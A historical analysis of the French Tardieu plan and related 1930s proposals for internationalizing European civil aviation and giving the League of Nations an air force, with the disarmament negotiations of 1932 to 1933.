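If countries had contributed in proportion to their existing subsidies and received orders in proportion to their contributions, Italian factories would have gained much more work and Dutch factories would have lost most of theirs. The Dutch manufacturer Fokker was the most successful exporter in Europe, and airlines outside the Netherlands used 115 of the 142 Dutch-built aircraft. A guaranteed share of orders would have suited French manufacturers, who had only 9 of their 168 aircraft in service with foreign airlines.

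The main objection to shared orders is that they would have preserved the skills needed to build bombers. Germany would have had a strong claim to a large share of the orders on any measure of industrial capacity. France could have answered that no country with an aircraft industry would join a Union that closed that industry down, and that concentrating production in a few countries would leave all the others at their mercy.

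The French plan improved on supervision in one respect. It banned building heavy civil aircraft except to fill approved orders, so any heavy airframe an inspector found without an approved order would have been a violation. Under a supervised national system, a factory could build as many large airliners as its government would pay for, and the inspector would have to argue about what they were for. The ban would not have caught a design intended for both civil and military use, like the He 111.

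Under the plan's staffing quota, the companies would have chosen their directors and pilots from among the nationals of member states "in an equitable proportion", while ground staff could come from the country where they worked. The quota applied to a company as a whole, although people sometimes describe it as a system of mixed crews. A company could have met it with an all-German crew on one aircraft and an all-French crew on the next. Truly mixed crews would have been harder for a government to win over, but they would have needed extra training and a common language. They would have made no difference once the crew had landed and left the aircraft.

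### What the plan left open

The memorandum leaves several important matters "to be determined":

- the conditions for voting in the Assembly and the Council
- each state's share of the entrance payments
- the basis for calculating annual subsidies
- the legal status of the operating companies
- the proportion of directors and pilots from each country
- the conditions under which the League would supervise the Unions.

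It also does not say which states would sit on the Council or how anyone would choose the Managing Committee.

The voting rule mattered most, because whoever controlled the votes could settle much of the rest. If decisions had to be unanimous, any state could have kept a useless line open or blocked a change in how orders were distributed. If each state had one vote and a simple majority decided, the small countries could have set subsidies paid mostly by a few large countries.

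If votes had been proportional to payments, France and Italy would together have had 53 percent of them, based on the 1932 subsidies, even though their airlines depended heavily on public money. Britain, the Netherlands and Finland, the only countries whose airlines earned more from customers than from subsidies, would together have had about 6 percent.

France may have left the rule unspecified because any choice would have lost it some supporters. No version of the rule would have covered wartime use of the aircraft, because the League, not the Union, would have had the permanent right to requisition them.

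### Would an international owner have saved money?

France expected internationalization to reduce subsidies by ending needless competition and duplication. In 1932 airlines in Europe and around the Mediterranean received about 420 million French francs in direct subsidies and only 135 million from customers, according to Bouché. Governments spent at least another 150 million on facilities such as airports and beacons. The airlines carried 12.4 million tonne-kilometres of traffic, where one tonne-kilometre is one tonne carried for one kilometre. Bouché calculated that three or four ten-ton trucks, each driving 1,000 kilometres a day, could have carried the same traffic.

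Part of the trouble was that the airlines had too many aircraft and used them too little. Their roughly 630 aircraft were of 79 types and had 53 types of engine. The average aircraft flew 291 hours a year, compared with about 780 in the United States. American airlines flew almost three times the distance of European ones with a slightly smaller fleet and about half the staff. Bouché estimated that if European aircraft flew four hours a day with the same proportion of their space filled, less than a quarter of the fleet could carry the existing traffic.

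Many services were also seasonal. Luft Hansa flew about 130,000 kilometres in January 1932 and 1,130,000 in August. Much of its summer capacity must therefore have stood idle in winter.

National airlines often flew the same routes without cooperating. A Belgian company flew every day from London through Brussels and Cologne to Düsseldorf, a British company flew the same route as far as Cologne, and a German one flew from Cologne to Düsseldorf. Dutch and Swedish companies both flew between Amsterdam and Malmö in summer. Airlines had made some agreements to pool their services, but Bouché found far fewer than people generally supposed. Luft Hansa complained about the foreign share of German traffic even under pools it had negotiated itself.

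Two airlines could sometimes share a route without waste. British and French companies competed on the route between London and Paris, which carried about a sixth of all the traffic in Bouché's figures. A third company, Hillman, added a little traffic without a subsidy and without harming the others. The line between Bratislava and Zagreb carried only 11 tonne-kilometres a year for each kilometre of its length, compared with 5,274 between London and Paris. Closing or reorganizing quiet lines like that one would have saved more, but a government backed each of them.

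Bouché did not think cooperation between national companies would be enough, because the companies had no common aim. But he asked which country would give up its lines and go on paying the same subsidy into a general pool that might not serve its interests. He concluded that the problem was political and that experts could not solve it. The Spectator's *An International Air Service* (1935), a comment on his report, attributed the difficulty to each country's desire to develop manufacturing skill and flying experience at home for military reasons. If that is right, governments were buying something they wanted with the subsidies, and the prospect of saving the money would not have been very persuasive.

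The American comparison is also weaker evidence for an international owner than it first appears, because American airlines were private companies in a single country. Their results suggest that Europe would have gained from a large market without frontiers and from year-round services, but not that one body had to own the aircraft. European states might have made many of the same gains by letting one another's airlines fly freely. They were unwilling partly because they feared each other's aircraft, so the case for a Union had to depend mainly on security.

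Critics could add that a monopoly would have little reason to improve its aircraft, and Bouché's report contains some support for this argument. Swissair, a small company free to buy where it liked, was the first in Europe to import the fast Lockheed Orion from the United States, and its flights did much to interest other airlines in speed. KLM, the Dutch airline, helped Fokker develop new types and sold its older aircraft to less demanding airlines. Bouché hoped that companies would remain free to choose their own equipment rather than have to adopt a "uniform" technical system.

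On the other hand, airlines that hardly use their aircraft cannot afford to replace them often. An aircraft flown 291 hours a year takes almost 14 years to reach 4,000 hours, while one flown four hours a day takes less than three. A busy Union could therefore have renewed its fleet much faster than most national airlines, and its several operating companies would have kept some variety in the aircraft they chose. I expect the quota for orders would have done more damage than the monopoly, because a manufacturer with a guaranteed share has less reason to build a better aircraft.

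### Two later versions

The revised French plan of November 1932 was shorter and vaguer. The League of Nations' *Memorandum by the French Delegation* (1932) proposes a "European Air Transport Union", under which an international body would manage and supervise public air transport in Europe, with safeguards against military use. The plan does not mention ownership, entrance payments or the sharing of orders, though France may have meant to carry these over from April. It also gives the Union no voting rule, although it specifies majority votes for the League Council's decisions on aggression.

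Because the Union was limited to Europe, the United States' refusal to internationalize its own airlines mattered less. France still wanted all the great European air powers to join, including those off the continent, which in practice meant Britain.

The British writer Jonathan Griffin supplied some of the missing details in 1935, when he proposed a single company called World Airways. He would have sold its stock to the public, capped each nationality's share at 10 percent, and required a two-thirds vote before anyone could use the company in sanctions. If the cap had applied to votes, at least seven nationalities would have had to agree to such use, and any four holding the full 10 percent could have blocked it. That would have kept one or two great powers from taking control of the company, but it might also have made the company slow to act in a crisis.

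Selling stock would have given World Airways owners with an interest in running it well, but buyers would have been hard to find. Bouché calculated that without new subsidies, European airlines would have used up all their share capital in 14 or 15 months. Investors would have wanted either a much more efficient airline or a promise of public money, and governments that provided the money would probably have wanted a say in how the company spent it. Australia and New Zealand revived the idea of international ownership in 1944.

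### Seizing the aircraft on the first day of a war

Under the April plan, member states would have promised not to requisition or capture the Union's aircraft and to help the League if it requisitioned them. But the aircraft would have used the states' own airports, and national workshops would have done the heavy repairs. A state willing to start a war might well have broken its promise.

Suppose that a state with Germany's share of the European fleet attacks a neighbour and seizes every Union aircraft on its territory the same morning. In 1932 Luft Hansa had 154 of the 623 aircraft on the European network, which together could have carried about 124 tonnes at the average load for the whole fleet. If the Union had cut the fleet to a quarter of its size, as Bouché's calculation suggests it could have, and spread it among countries in the same proportions, the state would seize fewer than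 40 aircraft, able to carry about 30 tonnes. If the Union had kept a large fleet to serve more passengers, the state would seize correspondingly more.

It would have little trouble operating them. Some of the Union's pilots and most of the local mechanics would be its own citizens, and it could add pilots from its air force. It would still have to fit bomb racks and sights, but the Union's efficiency would make this easier, because a state could prepare the equipment in secret much more easily for a fleet with a few standard types than for one with 79.

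Even so, the attacker would be worse off than if it had owned the aircraft. A state with a national airline could convert its airliners a few at a time in its own hangars and legally requisition the rest when war began. A state that waited until the first day of the war to seize Union aircraft would not have them ready as bombers when the fighting started. If it seized them earlier, flights to other countries would stop arriving, and those countries would know within hours that something was wrong. International ownership would have forced an attacker to choose between surprise and a larger bomber force. The value of the warning would have depended on how long conversion took and whether other states used that time.

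The state under attack would have made the same promise. The February plan let a state that had suffered illegal bombing use all its military aircraft, including those earmarked for the League, but neither French text makes a similar exception for airliners. The victim would have to wait for the League to requisition the aircraft outside the attacker's territory, nearly 120 of them in this example. These too would be unarmed, and they would be at airports in many countries, each of which would have to cooperate. The League could not have stopped a determined attacker with these aircraft alone, which helps to explain why France also wanted it to have bombers.

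## Deciding who would command the bombers

The military half of the Tardieu plan covered the bombers states would hand over to the League, the other forces they would lend it, and the political agreements France thought had to accompany them.

### Three classes of military aircraft

As with airliners, France classified military aeroplanes by unladen weight. It used two limits, *y* and *z*, and left both figures blank. The League of Nations text creates three classes:

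- States would transfer every military aeroplane heavier than *y* tons to the League, which would decide where to station them and organize their command.
- Aeroplanes between *z* and *y* tons would stay in national air forces, but only if their owners promised to put them at the League's disposal when it took common action under Article 16. The League would inspect them permanently.
- States could keep aeroplanes lighter than *z* tons and use them in all circumstances.

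If *y* had been 3 tonnes and *z* 1.5 tonnes, Britain would have had to hand over its new Heyford bombers, which weighed about 4.2 tonnes empty. It could have kept the Sidestrand, a medium bomber of about 2.7 tonnes, by earmarking it for the League. The Hart, a light bomber of just over a tonne, would have stayed wholly British. A Hart carried only about 230 kg of bombs, but the Air Commission thought even small loads could be effective against a city.

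The plan does not specify who would have flown the League's heavy bombers. If the League had borrowed crews from the previous owners, the same airmen would have flown many of the aircraft under a new commander.

France proposed extending the middle arrangement to some land and naval weapons. States could own long-range heavy artillery, large submarines, and capital ships with guns above 8 inches or a displacement above 10,000 tons only if they put them at the League's disposal. Britain would therefore have had to make its battleships available to the League in order to keep them.

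### Troops, ships and political conditions

France also wanted each state to contribute to a permanent police force that could cross any member's territory to occupy places where war threatened. France offered it a mixed brigade, a light naval division, and a group of reconnaissance and fighter aircraft. The League would arrange the command and inspect the units.

If war broke out anyway, states would send contingents to help the victim, and the size of each would depend on where the war was. For a war outside Europe, France offered a brigade, a light naval division, some aircraft and munitions, and equipment for land warfare without the men to operate it. For a war in Europe, it offered a full division, a larger naval force, and men to operate the equipment. If the aggressor bordered France, France would add further forces and agree on their size with the League at the time.

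This grading was realistic, because governments usually do more about wars close to home. It also meant the League could expect much more French help against Germany than against Japan, whose troops were fighting in China as the conference opened. These promises would bind states only if the forces available to the League reached a minimum total and the main powers contributed in fair proportion.

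France argued that the proposals would be "ineffective and even unthinkable" without certain political conditions. States would have to accept compulsory arbitration of their disputes, a definition of the aggressor, and international checks on their armaments. They would also need guarantees that the authority controlling the force would decide quickly and follow international law. France did not yet offer detailed proposals on any of these points. No state would have to carry out its promises until all the states had ratified the convention.

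### The release clause

France wanted the League to have superior air strength to prevent or punish aggression, but thought it equally important that a state under illegal bombardment could reply with everything it had. These aims were hard to combine, and France tried to reconcile them with a release clause. A bombed state could use all its military aircraft, including the earmarked ones, as soon as it notified the League. It would also be free of its obligations towards the aggressor.

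Illegal bombardment included bombing beyond a set distance behind the front line, unless the targets were air bases or long-range guns. The proposals also treated a flagrant breach of these rules as prima facie evidence that a state had gone to war in the sense of Article 16, on which the League's claim to earmarked aircraft also depended. A flagrantly illegal raid would therefore have let the victim keep its aircraft just when the League became entitled to call for them.

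Suppose the League owns 100 heavy bombers and six states have earmarked 150 aircraft each, so the League can call on 1,000. One of the six, state A, bombs the cities of another, state B. A keeps its aircraft in defiance of the treaty and B legally takes back its own, which leaves the League with 700, still comfortably more than A's 150.

The League would do worse in a wider war. If A and an ally bomb three other states, the two aggressors have 300 earmarked aircraft and the three victims recover 450. The League commands only 250, made up of its own 100 and the 150 of the one state that nobody has bombed. That is fewer than the aggressors have, although the League and the victims together have 700.

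The clause therefore mainly changed who commanded the aircraft. The victims would still be fighting the aggressor, but each would choose its own targets and could probably bomb the aggressor's cities in return, because the rules would no longer bind the victims. The League would lose control of the aircraft just when it most needed to stop the war from becoming an exchange of raids on cities.

States might also have found grounds to withhold their contingents. If five states had promised equal shares and the minimum was four-fifths of the total, the minimum would still be met if one of the five became the aggressor and withheld its share. But if the victim was also one of the five and kept its share at home, the total would fall below the minimum, and the other three could argue that their promises no longer applied. France did not specify whether forces that the victim was already using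 against the aggressor would count toward the minimum.

A state could also have abused the clause, since it required notice but no proof. In May 1940 German aircraft bombed the German city of Freiburg by mistake, and Germany blamed the Allies. Under the French rules, a government that made such a claim could have taken back its earmarked aircraft while other states were still trying to find out what had happened.

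Still, France had good reason to include the clause. Without it, states whose capitals were being bombed would probably have taken their aircraft back anyway, whatever they had signed, and fewer states would have joined. The clause did not cover the heavy bombers that the League itself would own, so its effect depended largely on *y*. A lower figure would have given the League a larger air force of its own and made it less dependent on aircraft that states could recall.

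### Contingents, volunteers and Noel Baker's police

Other governments also proposed international forces. The League of Nations' *Co-ordinating Table of the Draft Convention and of the Propositions* (1932) lists a Danish proposal for an air police fleet and a Bulgarian one for an international army. Haiti wanted every member to contribute in proportion to its population and resources, with sanctions against any state that failed to send its contingent. Sanctions would have addressed the risk that members would not send forces, but the League would have had to rely on other members to enforce them.

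In November 1932 France revised its plan. States would abolish their bombers but keep specialized air units, with more powerful aircraft than ordinary units, for the League of Nations to use. In the text that the League published, France also suggested an "organically international air force" that the League would maintain permanently. States would hand over their bombers to equip this force, which would recruit volunteers directly under national quotas.

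The revised plan let a state acting in legitimate self-defence recall its land contingent, and France compared the specialized air units to these contingents. The plan included no such release clause for the volunteer force. A bombed state would have had no squadrons of its own in that force to recall, so the force avoided the problem the clause created.

*A Spectator's Notebook* (1932), in The Spectator, welcomed the idea of a volunteer force, compared it to the French Foreign Legion and expected a rush of good recruits. France was proposing to abolish only national bombers, so national fighters would have remained alongside the volunteers, but the column assumed that national air forces would disappear.

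Philip Noel Baker published perhaps the most influential British scheme in 1934. He assumed that states had disbanded their air forces and that the remaining danger came from converted airliners. As Holman describes it, the League would recruit, equip and pay a single corps loyal only to it. The corps would start in Europe with 1,000 aircraft, mainly interceptors, fast fighters for shooting down bombers.

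Noel Baker put the cost of the League's force at no more than £20 million a year, or £20,000 per aircraft. This was a fifth of what European states were spending on their air forces, and they would divide the cost in the same way as the League's budget. They would save money only if they gave up those air forces. If they kept them as well, European air spending would rise by a fifth.

The table compares the three designs:

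| | Earmarked contingents | Volunteer force | Noel Baker's force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the aircraft | Member states | League | League |
| Crews | National units | Volunteers under quotas | European recruits, probably under quotas |
| Main aircraft | Military aircraft between *z* and *y* tons | Bombers from national air forces | Interceptors |
| National air forces | Remain, without the heaviest aircraft | Remain, without bombers | Abolished |
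| Can a bombed state recall its aircraft? | Yes | No such provision | No |

Noel Baker wanted the force's permanent bases to be in small countries, so that no powerful government could seize the aircraft and attack a weaker neighbour. He suggested Sweden and Spain, and perhaps Austria, Switzerland and Greece. The bases would have anti-aircraft guns and underground hangars that could withstand bombs and gas. The force would buy its aircraft from countries around the world so that an aggressor could not cut off its supply.

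Small countries were less likely to misuse the aircraft, but also less able to protect them. Spain was in a civil war within two years, and Germany annexed Austria in 1938. Distance was also a problem. Zurich is almost 800 kilometres from London, so a fighter flying at 350 kilometres an hour would have needed more than two hours to get there, and most fighters of the time could not have flown so far without refuelling. Noel Baker partly met this objection by adding mobile ground crews, and detachments at aerodromes across Europe to watch for signs of conversion.

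Eden told the conference in March 1933 that Britain preferred national contingents to an integrated force. J. M. Spaight agreed in a wartime article, *World Air Police*. He thought an integrated force could probably solve its problems of recruitment, bases and command, but that nobody could be sure of its morale. National contingents would at least have the quality of the great powers' air forces. He pointed to the Polish, Czech and Norwegian squadrons that fought well beside the British while remaining part of their own air forces.

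Those squadrons are good evidence that airmen of different nations could work together, but weaker evidence that national contingents would turn up when the League called, because the airmen's countries were already at war with Germany. L. E. O. Charlton, a retired air commodore and a socialist, insisted that only mixed units could develop an international spirit. It was uncertain how well mixed units would fight and whether national contingents would obey the League. The release clause suggests that obedience was the more serious problem, at least in a war between major powers.

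### Interceptors or bombers

Supporters disagreed about whether the League should be able to attack as well as defend. According to a speaker in Hansard (1935), Pierre Cot, the French air minister, had proposed at Geneva an air police to counter any state that seized its airliners and converted them into bombers. Interceptors suited this task because they only had to beat converted airliners flown by improvised crews.

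The Liberal MP Geoffrey Mander made the same case on 13 December 1933, when he asked the Commons to support an international police force. According to Hansard (1933), he thought trained fighter pilots would probably be enough. He reasoned that if a host country seized some of the fighters, they would be too light to make useful bombers, and the League's much larger fighter force elsewhere would soon deal with them. This is a strong argument for interceptors, since a host country would have gained far more by seizing a League bomber base.

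But Noel Baker's police would also have attacked the aggressor's aerodromes, a tactic he described as their "strongest weapon". If the aggressor still went on bombing cities after repeated warnings, he expected the League to mobilize the rest of the world's civil aircraft, escorted by his interceptors, to bomb the aggressor's cities until it stopped. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, a history of British naval and air pressure groups, points out the apparent inconsistency of a scheme against city bombing that ultimately relied on bombing cities in reprisal.

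Noel Baker answered that reprisals were a desperate last resort and that the force would probably deter an attack or destroy the aggressor's aerodromes first. Philip Mumford, a former air force officer, doubted that anyone could limit an interceptor force to interception. He expected attacks on military targets to follow, so he preferred to plan for them openly while ruling out attacks on civilians.

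Charlton was willing to go further, and imagined an international force answering an Italian attack on Egypt by bombing Italy's ports and dams until its people panicked and the war ended. By 1937, when it was clear that Germany and Italy would not join, he wanted a force of about 3,000 aircraft, one-third larger than the largest remaining national air force. Zaidi's chapter *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021) also finds that internationalists became more willing to use bombing as the fascist threat grew.

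The choice depended largely on what the League was supposed to prevent. In a world without air forces, interceptors could have protected cities from converted airliners, but they could not have stopped an invading army. France feared invasion as well as bombing, which helps explain why it wanted the League to have bombers, artillery and troops. But a League force able to stop an army could also have destroyed a city, so member states would have had to trust whoever commanded it.

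### Who would give the order

The Covenant generally required the League's Council to decide unanimously. Even Edward Spears, the Conservative MP who seconded Mander's motion, thought the Council as it stood could not direct an air force. He compared it to his grandmother and great-aunt trying to direct the village fire brigade when their house was on fire. Major John Hills, another Conservative, thought a crisis might be over before the Council's members could get their tickets to Geneva.

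Spears wanted to give command to a special body and to define aggression so precisely that the force could act without debate. The French plan of November 1932 proposed something similar for Europe. A state would be entitled to assistance if foreign forces attacked or invaded its territory, unless those forces were acting in self-defence or with the League's authorization. Commissions of foreign diplomats and military attachés already living in each country would help establish the facts. The Council would then decide by majority vote whether an attack had happened, without judging the quarrel behind it.

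Viscount Cranborne, a Conservative who had been at Geneva, replied that nobody could write a watertight definition of aggression. Japan's conquest of Manchuria, which began in 1931, supports his view. Japanese troops were already there to guard a railway, so a test based on who had crossed a frontier might not have worked at first. The test would have been clearer for a mass air raid on a foreign capital, although the attachés might have had trouble sending reports from a city that was being bombed.

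Interceptors would have made the decision easier. A commander could have had standing orders to shoot down any bomber attacking a city, whoever had started the war, just as police can stop a fight before a court decides who was to blame. The League would have had to name the aggressor before the force could bomb a country in reply. The demand for speed therefore fits Noel Baker's defensive role for the force much better than Charlton's.

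Noel Baker suggested that the force's chief of staff come from a small country such as Sweden or the Netherlands. Mander wanted a commander from a small state or the United States, and would have suspended all nationals of the aggressor from duty. The Conservative MP Charles Emmott objected that these rules excluded a number of very important people. Spears had defended suspension earlier in the debate by citing the Foreign Legion, which left its German members serving in Morocco during the First World War. The Legion had other work for them away from the fighting, but suddenly suspending pilots and specialist mechanics from a mixed air force could have disrupted every squadron at once.

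### Whether a world state had to come first

Before the war, Spaight, a jurist at the Air Ministry, was a leading critic of the international air force. He argued that no nation would let the League decide questions of war and peace, and cited the failure of the Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance and the Geneva Protocol. He thought such a force could not exist until the League became a "super-State", or at least until Europe federated. Until then he preferred to supplement the Covenant with regional guarantees like the Locarno treaties of 1925, in which Britain and Italy promised to defend the frontiers between Germany and its western neighbours. National air forces acting together under such guarantees would already be a form of international air power.

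David Davies replied that the Covenant had already taken away the right to go to war except under certain conditions, so an international force would not require states to give up anything more. This is a good answer about the right to start a war, but a state could also value its right to stay out of one. The Covenant let each member decide whether to send forces, whereas the French plan would have obliged members to assist. Under Noel Baker's scheme, a state would have had no squadrons of its own to send, and it would have depended on the League's decision for its own defence. Spaight seems to have been right that this was a large transfer of power.

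Emmott argued that supporters had to choose between joint action by states against an aggressor, which Article 16 already provided for, and a real police force, which needed a sovereign government behind it. The League was not a sovereign government. A later speaker answered that Article 16 had failed because it was not automatic and the powers were not prepared to use it. This explains why supporters wanted a standing force, but it is unclear why the same powers would create one.

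Clement Attlee accepted that the force would lead to a world state and supported it for that reason. He said English nobles must once have resented losing their right to wage private war, but the king's peace had still replaced it. Kings usually imposed that peace by force, however, while the League needed its members' consent. Attlee also thought a police force could not succeed if the states beneath it stayed armed, so nations would have to give up all their armies, navies and air forces.

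*Notes and Comments*, a newspaper column, reported that Eden, replying for the government, agreed that the force could work only once the world had cut its arms far below their existing level. He concluded that the force would have to wait. Supporters thought states would not disarm that far without a force to protect them. If both were right, states could have escaped the deadlock only by disarming and creating the force together, in one agreement or in small matching stages. France proposed stages in November 1932, and acknowledged that its plan would depend on growing confidence between nations.

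### Whose peace it would enforce

Some of the sharpest critics were on the left. Helena Swanwick, a pacifist who had led the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, opposed military sanctions on moral grounds. She also argued that a knock-out blow would probably come without warning, so the international force could do little except devastate the aggressor afterwards. A state that expected the League to rule against it, she added, might attack before the ruling.

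Noel Baker's interceptors partly met her first objection, provided that national air forces no longer existed and the aircraft were close enough. Her second was harder to answer because it applied to any force that took time to assemble. A standing force too strong for any state to defeat would have reduced the temptation to strike first, but the Tardieu plan's earmarked contingents might have increased it.

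The communist journalist Tom Wintringham mocked the assumption that an international police force would be benevolent. He argued that this assumption came naturally in a comfortable London suburb, but that working people had a different experience of the police. H. N. Brailsford, a socialist journalist, liked the idea of an international force, but only after a federation of socialist states had replaced nationalism. He feared that the existing League would use such a force to create "a stifling international despotism".

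Davies had tried to guard against this danger with a rule that the force could never intervene in a member's domestic affairs. The rule would not have protected people in colonies, however, and a suggestion by Attlee illustrates Wintringham's point well. Attlee, who was not an imperialist by the standards of the time, suggested that the force take over the air policing of "unquiet areas on the borders of civilisation", as the Royal Air Force was doing in Iraq.

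Whatever France's private motives were, its plan also favoured it over Germany. The February text allowed states to include earmarked aircraft in the air forces "they are entitled to possess", and the Treaty of Versailles entitled Germany to none. France could have kept earmarked medium bombers and taken them back if Germany bombed it, while Germany would have had no military aircraft to take back. France also promised its largest contingents for wars against its neighbours, which suited its own defence as well as the League's. The force would also have upheld frontiers that Germany wanted to change.

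France would still have had to give up its heaviest bombers and admit League inspectors to its air bases. The November version was also fairer, because it included a promise to equalize the military status of European states gradually and to let them share equally in common action. Under the quotas, German volunteers could have served beside French ones in the League's air force.

Mander hoped that this kind of equal participation might satisfy Germany. But he wanted the force to serve a system in which impartial bodies could also revise treaties, so that the force would not simply preserve the 1919 settlement. He admitted that the French plan had no such body, and that other governments would have to press France to accept one.

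## Getting governments to agree, 1932 to 1936

When Tardieu presented the French plan on 5 February 1932, most delegations had no power to accept it. Time's *Arms for Disarmament* reported that only 20 of the 57 had full powers from their governments. Tardieu asked them to choose between a League with executive authority and one "paralyzed by the intransigencies of national sovereignty", as Time quoted him.

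The first reactions were discouraging. German delegates protested that they could find no disarmament in the plan. Italian delegates joked that Tardieu had faced 57 armed states and proposed to create a 58th. Even Lord Cecil, who in 1922 had suggested setting aside aeroplanes for the common defence, thought France should first say which arms it would give up.

The plan included some disarmament, but its weight limits were still blank, so nobody could tell whether France was offering hundreds of bombers or only a few.

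The U.S. Department of State's *List of Papers* for 1932, a summary of American diplomatic correspondence, records that on 11 February the Soviet delegation criticized the idea of a League army and proposed total disarmament instead. Two weeks later the General Commission rejected the Soviet proposal and accepted a British one to work from the draft convention of 1930. The French plan then had to compete with other governments' proposals for changing that draft.

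Delegates put off the major questions until after the French and German elections. In a resolution on 17 March, the Air Commission asked the Bureau, the conference's steering committee, to prepare an "objective documentary study" of the official proposals for internationalizing civil aviation (League of Nations, 1932). France followed in April with a detailed memorandum on the Air Transport Unions.

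On 13 April Uruguay's delegate unexpectedly spoke in favour of a League force like the one France had proposed. The next day Uruguay's foreign minister assured the American minister in Montevideo that his government would disavow any delegate who opposed the United States, although it generally supported proposals to strengthen the League.

### From offensive weapons to the Hoover plan

On 11 April the American delegate, Hugh Gibson, had taken a different approach and proposed abolishing the most aggressive land weapons, including tanks and heavy mobile guns. A week earlier, officials in Washington had agreed that the United States could also give up bombers, but only if other states gave up submarines. They told Gibson to discourage any attempt to extend the proposal to ships and aircraft. Tardieu attacked the proposal and suspected the British had helped write it.

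On 22 April the General Commission adopted a British resolution in favour of "qualitative disarmament", which meant giving up whole classes of weapon instead of reducing the numbers of every kind. France was the only state to oppose it directly. The Commission then asked its technical bodies which weapons were the most offensive, which led to the Air Commission's long discussion of weights and bomb loads.

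Germany moved in May to class all military aviation as offensive. According to the Wanganui Chronicle, this would have made all of it subject to abolition or internationalization, but the Air Commission rejected the motion by 22 votes to 7. The Commission agreed instead that all air armaments could be used offensively to some extent, without prejudice to their defensive uses. Since this applied to every military aircraft, it did not help the General Commission decide which ones to abolish.

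President Herbert Hoover tried to break the deadlock on 22 June with a plan to cut the world's armaments by nearly a third. For air forces, he proposed that states abolish all bombers and prohibit all bombing. The plan was much easier to understand than the Air Commission's report, but somebody would still have had to decide which aircraft counted as bombers. It also did not cover airliners.

Italy accepted the Hoover plan at once, and Germany and the Soviet Union welcomed it. France objected that it offered no new security. On 7 July, Britain replied by proposing an international convention to set the limits of legal bombing. It also proposed limits on the number and unladen weight of states' military aircraft, with exceptions to the weight limit for troop carriers and flying boats.

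### The resolution of 23 July 1932

Before the summer recess, the General Commission tried to record what the delegates had agreed on. The air section of its 23 July resolution, reproduced in the League of Nations documents, absolutely prohibited air attacks on civilians. It also abolished all bombing between the parties, but only "subject to agreement" on measures to make the ban effective, including limits on the number and characteristics of military aircraft. The measures also included publicity and an international regime for civil aircraft, which France could claim as a success.

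Hoover's influence is clear in the second rule, but the Commission had dropped his proposal to abolish bombers and attached a condition that depended on further negotiation. A state could therefore vote in July to end bombing and still keep its bombers until it was satisfied with the control of other countries' airliners.

The Commission adopted the resolution by 41 votes to 2, with 8 abstentions. Germany and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Italy abstained. Germany complained that the resolution did not recognize its equality of rights, and announced that it would stay away from the conference until the other powers recognized it. The conference's main agreement on aviation therefore lacked the consent of Germany, the country whose airliners worried France most.

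In October de Madariaga reported to the Bureau on how to turn the resolution into treaty articles. He warned that the first rule would remain "purely theoretical" unless states abolished bombing or limited it to military targets, so he wanted to settle the second rule first. He proposed an Air Committee to work out the measures that the second rule depended on. The conference's technical bodies had not yet studied numerical limits on air forces.

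Germany returned after a declaration of 11 December in which Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted its claim to equality of rights "in a system which would provide security for all nations". Each side could stress the part it preferred, equality or security. It was unclear whether equality in the air meant that Germany could have military aircraft or that the others would give theirs up.

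### Who would abolish air forces, and on what terms

Abolishing military aviation would have settled that question, and the idea had a surprising range of supporters. In March 1932 the US War Department privately told its representative in Geneva that total abolition was the most acceptable of the proposals for limiting aviation. The US Navy Department, consulted at the same time, preferred to define which targets could be attacked, whatever the weapon.

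Supporters disagreed about whether to set a condition about airliners. The German motion of May 1932 set none, whereas Persia had insisted on one. France argued in its April memorandum, published by the League of Nations, that the Air Commission had already accepted that any limit on air forces, and especially their abolition, would depend on measures to keep civil aviation out of war.

On 2 November 1932, members of the House of Commons tried to get Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald to promise a debate before the government agreed to such a bargain. He replied that he did not intend to depart from normal practice in important negotiations, according to a report in Papers Past. On 17 November, Britain proposed an inquiry into abolishing all military and naval aircraft together with effective international control of civil aviation.

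Britain also suggested substantial interim cuts. The leading air powers would first reduce their forces to the British level, and then all of them, including Britain, would cut by a third. If Britain had 900 aircraft and another state had 1,500, the other state would cut 600 before Britain cut any, and then each would cut 300, leaving both with 600.

The table shows how the main proposals differed:

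| Proposal | What would happen to military aircraft | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, February 1932 | Abolished with all other arms | Total disarmament by everyone |
| Germany, May 1932 | All abolished or internationalized | None concerning airliners |
| Hoover, June 1932 | Bombers abolished | Part of a general cut in arms |
| France, November 1932 | National bombers abolished | League air force and European Air Transport Union |
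| Britain, November 1932 | Inquiry into abolishing all | Effective international control of civil aviation |

In July 1934 the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, told the Commons that he did not think any government had explicitly opposed abolition (Hansard (1934)). He added that abolition was generally recognized to be impracticable without measures to prevent the misuse of civil aircraft. The lack of open opposition is weak evidence of support, because a government that wanted to keep its air force did not have to reject abolition as long as nobody had found an acceptable way to control civil aircraft.

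### The Air Committee, February and March 1933

The British proposal came before the General Commission on 16 February 1933, two and a half weeks after Adolf Hitler became German chancellor. Eden warned that unless governments regulated air development, it would "bring stark tragedy in its train", according to Papers Past's *Military Aviation*. He argued that governments could not abolish air armaments without international control of civil aviation.

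Gibson replied that the peculiar geographical position of the United States made such control neither feasible nor desirable there, as the Taranaki Daily News reported in *Regulation of Aviation* (1933). His point was reasonable as far as the danger to Europe was concerned, since American airliners could not cross the Atlantic to bomb it. But they could easily reach Canada and Mexico, and Britain was proposing that the United States give up its air force too.

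The Commission referred the matter to an Air Committee of 18 powers under de Madariaga, which began work on 20 February. The Hawera Star's *Air Control Plans* (1933) said the committee's main task was to find out whether governments could agree on effective international control and apply it universally. Arthur Henderson, the former British foreign secretary who presided over the conference, hoped the committee would finish in two weeks, according to the Hawera Star's *Air Control Proposals* (1933).

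On the committee's first day, a Conservative MP asked MacDonald whether the government wanted to put Imperial Airways, Britain's subsidized airline, under international control. MacDonald answered that the question would not arise until the committee had discussed whether effective control was possible (Hansard (1933)). The air minister, Lord Londonderry, told delegates in Geneva that day that control must not hamper the fullest development of aviation, as Baldwin later recalled in Hansard.

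Britain therefore asked for control strict enough to make it safe to abolish air forces, but light enough not to hold back airlines. France believed international ownership could meet both requirements, but Britain had not accepted it and had no detailed alternative to offer the committee.

The committee sent governments a set of questions but did not reach an agreement. It last met on 17 March, the day after MacDonald presented a complete draft convention that assigned the same problem to another body. Sir Philip Sassoon gave the date of this last meeting in Hansard (1936), but said it was a meeting of the "Air Commission". He probably meant the Air Committee, because the minutes of the larger Commission end in June 1932.

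### The declaration of 3 April 1933

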